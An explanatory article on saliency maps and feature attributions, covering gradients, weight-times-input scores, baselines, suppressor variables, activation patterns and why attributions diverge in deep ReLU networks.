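# What saliency maps can and cannot explain about a model's decision: linear contribution scores and gradients in deep networks

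## What is a saliency map?

A saliency map scores how important each feature of an input is to one prediction by one model. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. For images, people usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture. Researchers also call the scores feature attributions. Interest in them grew after 2012, when a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition challenge by a wide margin. In the course chapter *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) writes that such networks are hard to interpret because their computations are too long to follow and their inputs, single pixels, mean little on their own. A saliency map summarizes the computation by linking the input directly to the output, leaving out the steps in between.

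### Classifiers, class scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns a class score (or logit) for each class. For each class, a linear classifier has one weight per feature and a bias. To compute a class score, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias. Lecture slides by Batra at Georgia Tech use an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The dog class has weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and a bias of 3.2, so its score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat class scores −96.8 and the ship class 60.75, so the classifier predicts dog.

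The softmax function then turns class scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Each probability therefore depends on every score, and a class can become more probable just because the scores of other classes fall. This is one reason to explain the class score rather than the probability.

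A deep network places hidden layers between the features and the class scores. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values below it, adds a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer computes

h = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁), then z = hW₂ + b₂,

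where x is the list of features, h the hidden layer, z the class scores, and the Ws and bs hold the weights and biases. Depth would add nothing without the ReLU. ESIEE's *Neural Networks*, a course page, shows this by multiplying out: two linear layers in a row collapse into one, with weights W₁W₂.

Many saliency methods use derivatives. A derivative is a function's rate of change at a point. For example, the function that squares its input gives 9 at 3 and 9.0601 at 3.01, so increasing the input by 0.01 increases the output by about 0.06, six times as much. As the step shrinks, this ratio approaches 6, which is the derivative at 3. The derivative depends on the point, and at 1 it is only 2. A function of many inputs has one derivative for each input, found by changing that input while the others stay fixed, and the list of these derivatives is the gradient. The raw gradient of a class score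 is this list taken over the input features. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights and is the same for every image, but for a deep network it varies from input to input. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the network's whole gradient in one backward pass.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Someone who asks which features mattered may be asking about sensitivity, which is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, or about contribution, which is how much of the current output a feature accounts for. These two measures can rank the same features in opposite orders, even in a very simple model.

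Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The sensitivities are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better invested in B. If the person has put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B, however, A contributes 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars and B contributes 10,000. B therefore ranks first by sensitivity and A by contribution. Both rankings are correct, but only the contributions depend on how much the person invested.

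For images, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the contrast with two questions about a car detector. Sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?", while contribution concerns "what makes this image a car?". *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) analyses a photograph of a scooter that shows the difference. The sensitivity map highlighted stretches of empty street, which makes sense because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score. But empty street is not evidence of a scooter, so a reader who takes the map for a list of the evidence in the picture will misread it.

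Unlike sensitivity, a feature's contribution has to be measured against a baseline, a reference input that shows what the input would look like without the feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. It uses a black image for object recognition and suggests an all-zero vector for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, lists other common choices, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image.

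The choice of baseline can change which input contributes most. In the savings example, the baseline was zero in both investments. If the baseline is instead a person with 95,000 dollars in A and nothing in B, then A accounts for 5,250 dollars of the difference and B for 10,000, so B now contributes more. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heat map has meaning only together with the choices used to produce it.

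Contribution scores have completeness if they add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. In the savings example, the scores of 5,250 and 10,000 add up to 15,250, the gap between the two people's predicted capital. Other authors call this property summation to delta, efficiency or conservation. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check on the accounting, most clearly desirable when the output's numerical value matters, as when a model sets insurance premiums. But completeness is a weak constraint. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map has as many unknowns as there are features and only one total to match, so infinitely many maps fit. For example, a map that gives one arbitrary pixel the entire score satisfies completeness.

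### The first maps

Gradient explanations predate the deep-learning boom. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the predicted class probability. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in the corresponding input feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly. They tested this on iris flowers, handwritten digits and chemical compounds. For the compounds, the explanations agreed with what chemists know about toxic groups of atoms.

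Work on deep image classifiers began with a more direct experiment, called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph, reran the network at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, so strong activity inside a network can be a poor guide to what affects its output.

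Zeiler and Fergus called occlusion a sensitivity analysis, and many later authors have kept the name. In the terms used here, it is closer to contribution, because it removes a whole piece of the input and measures the full effect, with the grey square as a local baseline. Its appeal is that every score records something the model did. But Bau notes that the square's shape and filling are arbitrary, since a circle or a blur could be used instead, and that one map takes hundreds of runs of the network. Ancona and colleagues got different maps when they varied the size of the patch on one image, and the main subject stood out only under the larger patches. An image with a grey hole in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so part of a drop in score may be a reaction to the hole.

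The same paper introduced a faster technique, the deconvolutional network, for tracing an activation inside the network back to the pixels that caused it. Zeiler and Fergus kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero, and ran the layers in reverse. To reverse max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, they put the signal back at the position of that maximum. They then passed it through a ReLU and through transposed copies of the layer's filters, the small grids of weights that the network applies across the image, and repeated these steps until they reached the pixels.

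A month later, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented the gradient maps that largely gave the term "saliency map" its present meaning. The method computes the raw gradient of the class score, takes absolute values, and keeps the largest of the red, green and blue values for each pixel. This takes one backward pass, while occlusion needs hundreds of runs. The paper also showed that the deconvolutional network computes nearly the same thing. The two methods differ at the ReLUs, where the gradient passes only if the unit's original input was positive, and the deconvolutional signal passes only if the signal coming back is positive.

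Simonyan and colleagues motivated the method with a linear classifier, in which, they wrote, the magnitude of the weights defines the importance of the pixels. This equates importance with sensitivity, and they gave no argument for doing so. A pixel with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing to the score, yet it ranks high on such a map. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look alike. The maps were still useful as a starting point for outlining objects. Using them this way in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, Simonyan and colleagues had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's rate was 29.9%, but unlike their network, the winner had learned from marked object positions. Large gradients evidently cluster on objects. It is less clear whether the network relied on those particular pixels, since any procedure that outlined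 the main object would have done well.

The next method was to multiply the gradient by the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) noted in *Not Just A Black Box*, a paper about another method called DeepLIFT, that this substantially improved saliency maps. Ancona and colleagues write that gradient times input was originally meant to sharpen the maps, but that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself, which the multiplication copies onto the map. They also see a better reason to use it. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, while the product estimates a feature's contribution by approximating how much the score would change if the feature were set to zero. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier but can be badly wrong in deeper networks, and integrated gradients and related methods are attempts to correct this.

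### What people use the maps for

Developers use saliency maps to debug networks. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes photographs that an image network mislabelled for no visible reason. Maps for the wrong labels highlighted blurred shapes that resembled a walking stick and a vacuum cleaner, and the post suggests using those images as negative training examples.

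Saliency maps are also used to detect shortcuts, which are features that accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. Wang and colleagues repeat the common example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. High accuracy on similar data does not reveal this problem, because the test pictures contain snow too. Samek and colleagues looked for shortcuts across a standard photograph collection by adding up contribution scores inside and outside the box around each object. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the score lay inside the box. For chairs and sofas, the surroundings contributed much more. This may be a shortcut or a sensible use of context, and someone who knows the task has to judge, because the map does not show which.

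In medicine, researchers hope that doctors can check the highlighted part of a scan against their own reading. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that this could help doctors learn a model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. They applied their method to a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images.

Explanations can also be used for recourse. A person refused a loan, for example, wants to know what to change to get a different decision. Contribution scores don't show this, because the feature with the largest contribution may be one the person cannot change, or one that would barely affect the model's score if changed. Gradients are closer to what the person needs, because they measure how sensitive the score is to each feature. Baehrens and colleagues had a similar purpose in drug discovery, where chemists must decide how to modify a promising compound.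 But a gradient covers only very small changes, and a refused applicant usually needs a large one. Counterfactual explanation methods, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate family, search directly for a small change to the input that alters the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

All these uses assume that the map describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge would then trust the prediction because of reasons the model did not use.

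People cannot tell by looking at a saliency map whether it is faithful to the model or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one, so human approval measures plausibility. For example, a heat map centred on a dog's face looks right because people recognise dogs by their faces. If the network had used the grass instead, a faithful map would highlight the grass and look worse to people.

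Saliency maps that improve people's decisions don't necessarily reflect the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although none of the maps had anything to do with the model's reasoning.

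They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as all or nothing, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and will always disagree with the model on some input. They want researchers to assess how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. This has proved difficult because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and compare a saliency map with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the substitutes that researchers use for this comparison as resting on different assumptions and possibly capturing different aspects of faithfulness, and says that validating them is still an open problem.

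## What can a weight-times-input score reveal about a linear classifier's decision?

In a linear classifier, a saliency map can account for a class score exactly. If a class has weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b, its score for an input x is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A linear classifier's output is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ plus a bias. Each product involves a single feature, so wᵢxᵢ is the contribution score of feature i. The bias is the output for an all-zero input, so the contribution scores add up to the output minus the output at a zero baseline, a property called completeness. With another baseline x′, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the bias cancels out.

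Each product wᵢxᵢ is also the exact amount by which the score falls when feature i is set to zero, whatever values the other features have. Setting several features to zero lowers the score by the sum of their products. In the savings model of Ancona and colleagues, investment B has the larger weight, but A makes the larger contribution. Removing A lowers the forecast by 105,000 dollars and removing B lowers it by 10,000, whichever is removed first. The paper gives B's contribution as 1,000 dollars, which is a misprint, because completeness requires the two contributions to add up to the forecast of 115,000 dollars.

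Ancona and colleagues call the general property Sensitivity-n: for any n features, the scores add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion of one feature at a time. They proved that these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and that all of them then give the same scores. One score per feature cannot represent effects that features have only in combination. One shallow network they trained to classify film reviews came close to the linear case, because each word contributed almost independently of its context.

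Weight-times-input scores for a linear classifier have no approximation error, and the choice of method makes little difference. If a weight-times-input map still misleads someone, they have misinterpreted the scores.

### Why one class beat another

A contribution score measures how much a feature adds to one class's score, but the classifier chooses by comparing the scores of different classes. Suppose that class A has weights (2, 1), class B has weights (2, −1), neither has a bias, and the input is (3, 1). Class A scores 6 + 1 = 7 and class B scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the classifier chooses A. Feature 1 adds 6 points to both classes, so it doesn't affect the choice, even though it accounts for 6 of the 7 points in the map for A. The difference between the two scores has weights (0, 2), so feature 2 accounts for all of A's lead. If feature 2 were −1, the classifier would choose B by 7 to 5.

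The explanation also depends on which class A is compared with. A third class, C, has weights (0, 1) and scores 1 on the same input. Feature 2 adds the same amount to A and C, so this time feature 1 accounts for A's whole lead over C.

| Quantity explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Score of A minus score of B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of A minus score of C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

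Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. The ratio of A's probability to B's is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, here *e*² or about 7.4. Adding the same number to a feature's weight in every class therefore changes every single-class map but none of the probabilities. For example, subtracting 2 from the weight of feature 1 in all three classes reduces its contribution to A from 6 to 0. Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can have quite different maps for class A, although their maps for A minus B are the same.

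The difficulty does not arise when a two-class classifier computes only one score and decides by its sign, because that score is already a difference. The suppressor examples below use a classifier of this kind.

### The same decision in another coding

Contribution scores also depend on how someone has coded the inputs. Suppose that a medical model has a feature that is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, with a weight of 2. It contributes 2 to a smoker's score and nothing to a non-smoker's. Another programmer might code the same fact as 1 for non-smokers, replacing x by 1 − x. The model can compute the same score as before with a weight of −2 and a bias that is 2 higher, since

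2x + b = −2(1 − x) + (b + 2).

Now the feature contributes nothing for a smoker and −2 for a non-smoker. Both versions give every patient the same score, but only the first version's map attributes any of a smoker's score to smoking.

A feature's weight-times-input score depends on where its measurement scale places zero, but not on the size of the unit. If a model has a weight of 0.5 per degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C contributes 10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 degrees, the equivalent weight is about 0.278, and the contribution is about 18.9, with a bias about 8.9 lower to compensate. The raw gradient changes because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller, while the contribution changes only because the zero point moves. Converting metres to centimetres would leave the contribution unchanged because both scales have the same zero.

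Neural networks inherit the problem. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network with the same weights, changing only the biases of the first layer. If the inputs shift by m, a first-layer unit can cancel the shift through its bias:

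w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

The two networks therefore give identical outputs for corresponding images, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. Their raw gradients were also identical, but gradient times input produced different maps. In the first coding, the black background has the value 0, so its score is always 0. In the second, the white strokes of the digit are 0 and the background is −1, so only the background can have a nonzero score. Inverting an image's colours, which replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, also moves the zeros from the background to the strokes.

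Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift to produce a map they wanted. For an image x shifted by m, gradient times input equals the gradient multiplied by x + m, so the shift needed for a desired map s is m = s/gradient − x at each pixel. They used a drawing of a cat as s and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting map for the digit showed a cat. Integrated gradients also produced a map showing a cat, both with a zero baseline and with a black image as the baseline.

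Kindermans and colleagues concluded from this that a reliable method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that its map should stay the same under any transformation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The arithmetic was still correct, however. Gradient times input measures contributions relative to zero, and the shift changed which image zero stands for. If the baseline moves with the data, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so does the map. Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed the first test because black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, which fell by 1 along with everything else. The same baseline failed the second test, where the shift had the shape of a cat, because a uniform image cannot move with such a shift.

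They acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but they wanted a solution that does not depend on knowing the shift in advance. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in a map of a digit but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text. A weight-times-input map makes sense to a reader who knows what zero means for each feature. Zero is a natural starting point for a word count but not for a temperature in Celsius, and after a developer subtracts the average image from the data, a pixel value of zero no longer means black.

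### A high score without information about the class

A large contribution need not mean that a feature carries information about the class, even when the coding and the baseline are sensible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. If z is the class, either 1 or −1, then

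x₁ = z + noise and x₂ = noise,

where the noise is the same in both channels and has nothing to do with the class. The second channel alone predicts the class no better than a coin toss. The first alone does poorly if the noise is large. With weights of 1 and −1, however, a linear classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = z and is always right.

Suppose the class is 1 and the noise is 3. The inputs are then 4 and 3, and their contributions are 4 and −3. If the noise is −3 instead, the inputs are −2 and −3, and their contributions are −2 and 3. The map then shows the uninformative channel as the only evidence for the correct class and the informative channel as evidence against it. In both cases, the contributions add up to exactly 1, the classifier's output.

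Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which cites work on suppressors from as early as 1941, explains them through causal diagrams. The class and the noise both affect x₁, which makes x₁ a collider, a variable with two causes. The causes are independent, but they become related once the collider's value is known. If x₁ is 4, for example, a noise value of 3 implies class 1 and a value of 5 implies class −1. So x₂ determines the class once x₁ is known, even though it carries no information about the class by itself.

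Suppressors also occur outside brain recordings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, and age would receive a score. In photographs, the background might act as a suppressor by indicating how bright the lighting was.

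Looking only at the highest-scoring features does not solve the problem, because a feature that is almost uncorrelated with the class can have the largest weight. In another example from the 2013 paper, the first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second channel has the same average in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

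Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a general version with Gaussian noise. The first feature is the class, 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best guess of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂. The best classifier subtracts this guess, so its weights are proportional to 1 and −c·s₁/s₂. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are

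w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²).

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c·s₁/s₂ is about 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only feature that carries information about the class. This weight is useful because subtracting the guess reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, which raises the share of correct decisions from about 87 to about 97 per cent.

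Wilming and colleagues then derived the scores that different explanation methods would give in this example. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, the usual forms of SHAP and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did two methods that measure how much performance drops when a feature is removed or shuffled. This matters because researchers often use such drops to judge whether a saliency map is faithful. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the training data as well as the model.

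These examples prove that suppressors can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the 2013 examples had unusually weak signals. They took a recording from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, cut it into short trials, and labelled the trials A or B at random. They added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in the A trials, so they knew which channels carried it. Linear classifiers gave weight to channels without the signal mainly when the signal was weak, and these channels rarely ranked among the top ten.

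This is some reassurance for people who read weight maps. But all the background activity came from one patient, and the experiment did not vary the correlation between channels, which gives rise to suppressors. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also concede that it is hard to know whether a real dataset is one of the safe cases.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy starts from the difference between two kinds of model. A classifier is a backward model, which starts from the measurements and recovers the signal. Its weights are a recipe for extraction, and a good recipe has to cancel noise as well as collect signal. A forward model runs in the other direction and describes how the signal shows up in each measurement. Their activation pattern converts the first kind of model into the second. For a single score f(x) = w·x + b, the pattern is

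a = Σw / Var(f(x)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Multiplying Σ by w gives the covariance of each feature with the score, so the entry for feature i is simply

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f(x)) / Var(f(x)).

This is also the slope of the line that best predicts feature i from the score. Haufe and colleagues proved that only this forward model leaves noise that is uncorrelated with the extracted signal.

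In the two-channel example, the score is z. The first channel's entry in the pattern is 1, and the second channel's is 0 because that channel contains only noise, which is unrelated to z. The second entry is also 0 in the Gaussian example. The covariance of x₂ with the score is w₁·c·s₁·s₂ + w₂·s₂², and substituting the two weights gives α·c·s₁·s₂ − α·c·s₁·s₂ = 0. In the example where the uninformative channel had twice the weight, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

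Brain researchers now use the conversion routinely enough that a standard software package includes it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to linear models of magnetic brain recordings and keeps only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as the class labels. PatternAttribution extends the idea to deep networks. It was the only method in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment whose map did not show the cat, because it relies on covariances, which do not change when a constant is added to the data.

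But unlike weight times input, an activation pattern describes where the extracted signal appears in the data. A feature with zero weight can have a large entry because it is correlated with features that the model uses. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern matches each feature's covariance with the target, which anyone can compute without training a model. In this case, the pattern reveals nothing about the model that a feature-by-feature look at the data would not. It is also a single map for the whole dataset, so it cannot explain why one patient's score was high and another's low.

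Weights and patterns are proportional when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so another possible remedy is to transform the data into uncorrelated features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests several such transformations on images with suppressor pixels. In principle, the resulting scores are harder to interpret than pixel scores, because each new feature is a mixture of old ones.

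### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to single predictions and to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, begins with a linear model that imitates the network around one input. LIME is one way to get it: LIME alters the input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model to them. PatternLocal then turns to the training data, giving more weight to examples that resemble the input. Across these weighted examples it computes

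aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where ỹ is the output of the linear model and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. The method uses ỹ instead of the true label because the aim is to explain the model and not the task.

A small example shows why the second step helps. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent random numbers, and let the class be the sign of s₁s₂. The model sees

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d.

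Here x₃ is a suppressor. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes d and recovers s₁s₂, so its sign always gives the correct class. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, this is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor has the same gradient component as x₁. Across the data, however, the covariance of x₃ is Var(d) with x₁ and −Var(d) with x₂. Its covariance with the output of the linear model with these weights is therefore (1 − 2 + 1)Var(d) = 0.

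The covariances in this calculation come from the full dataset and change if only nearby examples are used. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so the pattern turns back into the gradient, which gives weight to the suppressor. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to capture the shared noise but narrow enough for a linear model to fit the network.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which Tetris-like block shapes determine the class. In some images they smoothed the background noise, so that the network could use pixels near a shape to remove noise from the shape. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, PatternLocal's scores matched the true locations better than those of the other methods. When the shapes could also move and rotate over smoothed noise, PatternLocal still beat the other saliency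 methods but did no better, and sometimes worse, than two simple edge detectors, which don't use the network at all. The edge detectors did well because the shapes had sharp outlines. They failed on example brain scans with softer artificial lesions, where PatternLocal's maps lined up better with the lesions.

The researchers tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answers. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but someone with real data has no such answers and may get worse maps. PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input and line up with it, so that a given pixel represents roughly the same thing in each. Brain scans often meet this condition, unlike many ordinary photographs.

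### True to the model or true to the data?

Defenders of weight times input can reply that the classifier does use the suppressor. If the heartbeat channel came loose, the classifier's decisions would get much worse, and a map that gave this channel a score of zero would hide that dependence.

The reply draws on a distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), although that paper does not discuss suppressors. The distinction is between two versions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. To compute a feature's Shapley value, one reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes when that feature is revealed, and averages the change over all possible orders. To fill in the features not yet revealed, the interventional version draws values independently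 of the known features, while the observational version draws values that tend to occur together with the known ones.

For a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. This is weight times input with the average input as the baseline. The observational version shares credit among correlated features, including features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, its interventional value was zero, while the observational version gave it some credit.

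They argue that the right version depends on the purpose. For loan applicants who want to change a bank's decision, they recommend being true to the model. In a test on lending data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They recognise that this result was almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the interventional ranking orders features by how much setting them to the average changes the score.

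For scientific discovery, they recommend being true to the data. They used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, they found more of the 40 using the observational ranking than the interventional one. But they got similar results, in seconds instead of six hours, by using the interventional version and training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The choice of training method matters because many different weightings of near-duplicate features give almost the same predictions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a controversy.

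The distinction only partly supports the defenders when it is applied to suppressors. Weight times input is true to the model, and it credits the suppressor. But observational Shapley values, which are supposed to be true to the data, credit it too. Suppose x₁ = z + noise and x₂ is the same noise, so the output x₁ − x₂ equals z. Revealing x₂ first does not change the expected output, because the noise carries no information about the class. Revealing it second changes the expected output from an estimate based on x₁ to the exact value of z. If the noise is large, that estimate is close to zero, so x₂ gets nearly half the credit on average over the two orders. Wilming and colleagues found the same kind of result in their Gaussian example. Observational Shapley values account for correlations between features, but they do not limit credit to features associated with the class. Activation patterns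 come closer to doing so.

Haufe and colleagues (2026) challenge the reply by asking what it means for a model to use a feature. In their example, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is independent of it. The best linear model adds the two features and outputs exactly y, so its output is statistically independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a weight of 1. If x₂ changed in the real world, x₁ would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. The output changes only if someone edits the recorded value of x₂ and leaves x₁ alone.

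Weight-times-input scores can mislead an auditor who is checking a hiring model for discrimination. Suppose two groups are equally able, but a biased test lowers one group's marks by 5 points. A model that adds 5 points for membership of that group corrects the bias and rates both groups fairly. Weight times input still gives group membership a score of 5. If the auditor took this as evidence of discrimination and removed the feature, the test's bias would return to the ratings.

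Both sides are right about different interventions. Weight times input correctly predicts how the classifier's output changes when someone changes one recorded value and nothing else, as when a sensor fails or a developer removes a column without retraining. It does not predict how the output changes when a change in the world affects several features together, and it does not show that a feature is informative about the class. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. They object to the further conclusions people draw about bias, biology or treatment, and the suppressor examples are decisive against those conclusions.

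Their own criterion also has a gap. They propose that a method used for such purposes should give a non-zero score only to features that are statistically associated with the target. In the three-feature example used to introduce PatternLocal, x₁ and x₂ would fail this test along with the suppressor. The class is the sign of s₁s₂, so neither s₁ nor s₂ alone is associated with it, yet together they determine it. A deep network can use this combination, though a linear classifier cannot, so a criterion that tests one feature at a time would exclude features that matter. *cc-Shapley* makes the related point that variables can jointly carry information that none carries alone, and proposes using knowledge of how the variables cause one another.

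A developer needs such knowledge to interpret a high score on a watermark. A watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class is a shortcut, and a network that relies on it may fail on pictures without it. But a watermark may instead be a suppressor, which is unrelated to the class and useful only for removing a disturbance from other pixels. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a network that uses a suppressor watermark does not necessarily get worse on pictures without it. The watermark can receive a high score in both cases, so a developer cannot distinguish them from feature attributions alone.

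## Why do contribution scores and gradients come apart in deeper networks?

A linear classifier uses the same weights for every input, and both its gradient and its contribution scores come from those weights. A deep ReLU network also has a set of weights for any given input, but these weights vary across the input space, so multiplying the gradient by the input no longer gives dependable contributions, and the gradient itself becomes harder to interpret.

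### Effective weights

For any particular input, each hidden unit is either on, with its ReLU passing the value along unchanged, or off, with an output of zero. Given the pattern of on and off units, the rest of the computation is multiplication and addition. For the network with one hidden layer introduced earlier, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

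z = (xW₁ + b₁)DW₂ + b₂ = x(W₁DW₂) + (b₁DW₂ + b₂).

This is a linear classifier. Its weights, W₁DW₂, are the network's effective weights for this input, and the last bracket is its effective bias. A deeper network has one D for each hidden layer. Unless a unit is exactly at its threshold, a small enough change to the input does not switch any unit on or off, so the effective weights equal the raw gradient. A larger change can move the input into another region, where different units are active and the effective weights are different.

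A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂).

| Input | Output | Effective weights | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 12 − 10 = 2 | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| (2, −0.1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | (1, 10) | 2 and −1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 − 0 = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |

Although x₁ is 2 in every row, its effective weight falls from 1 to 0 in the last row, where both units are off.

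Some current networks do not have separate linear regions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most recent image models use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU instead of the ReLU. Their gradients change gradually with the input, so the linear function given by the gradient matches the network exactly only at the input itself.

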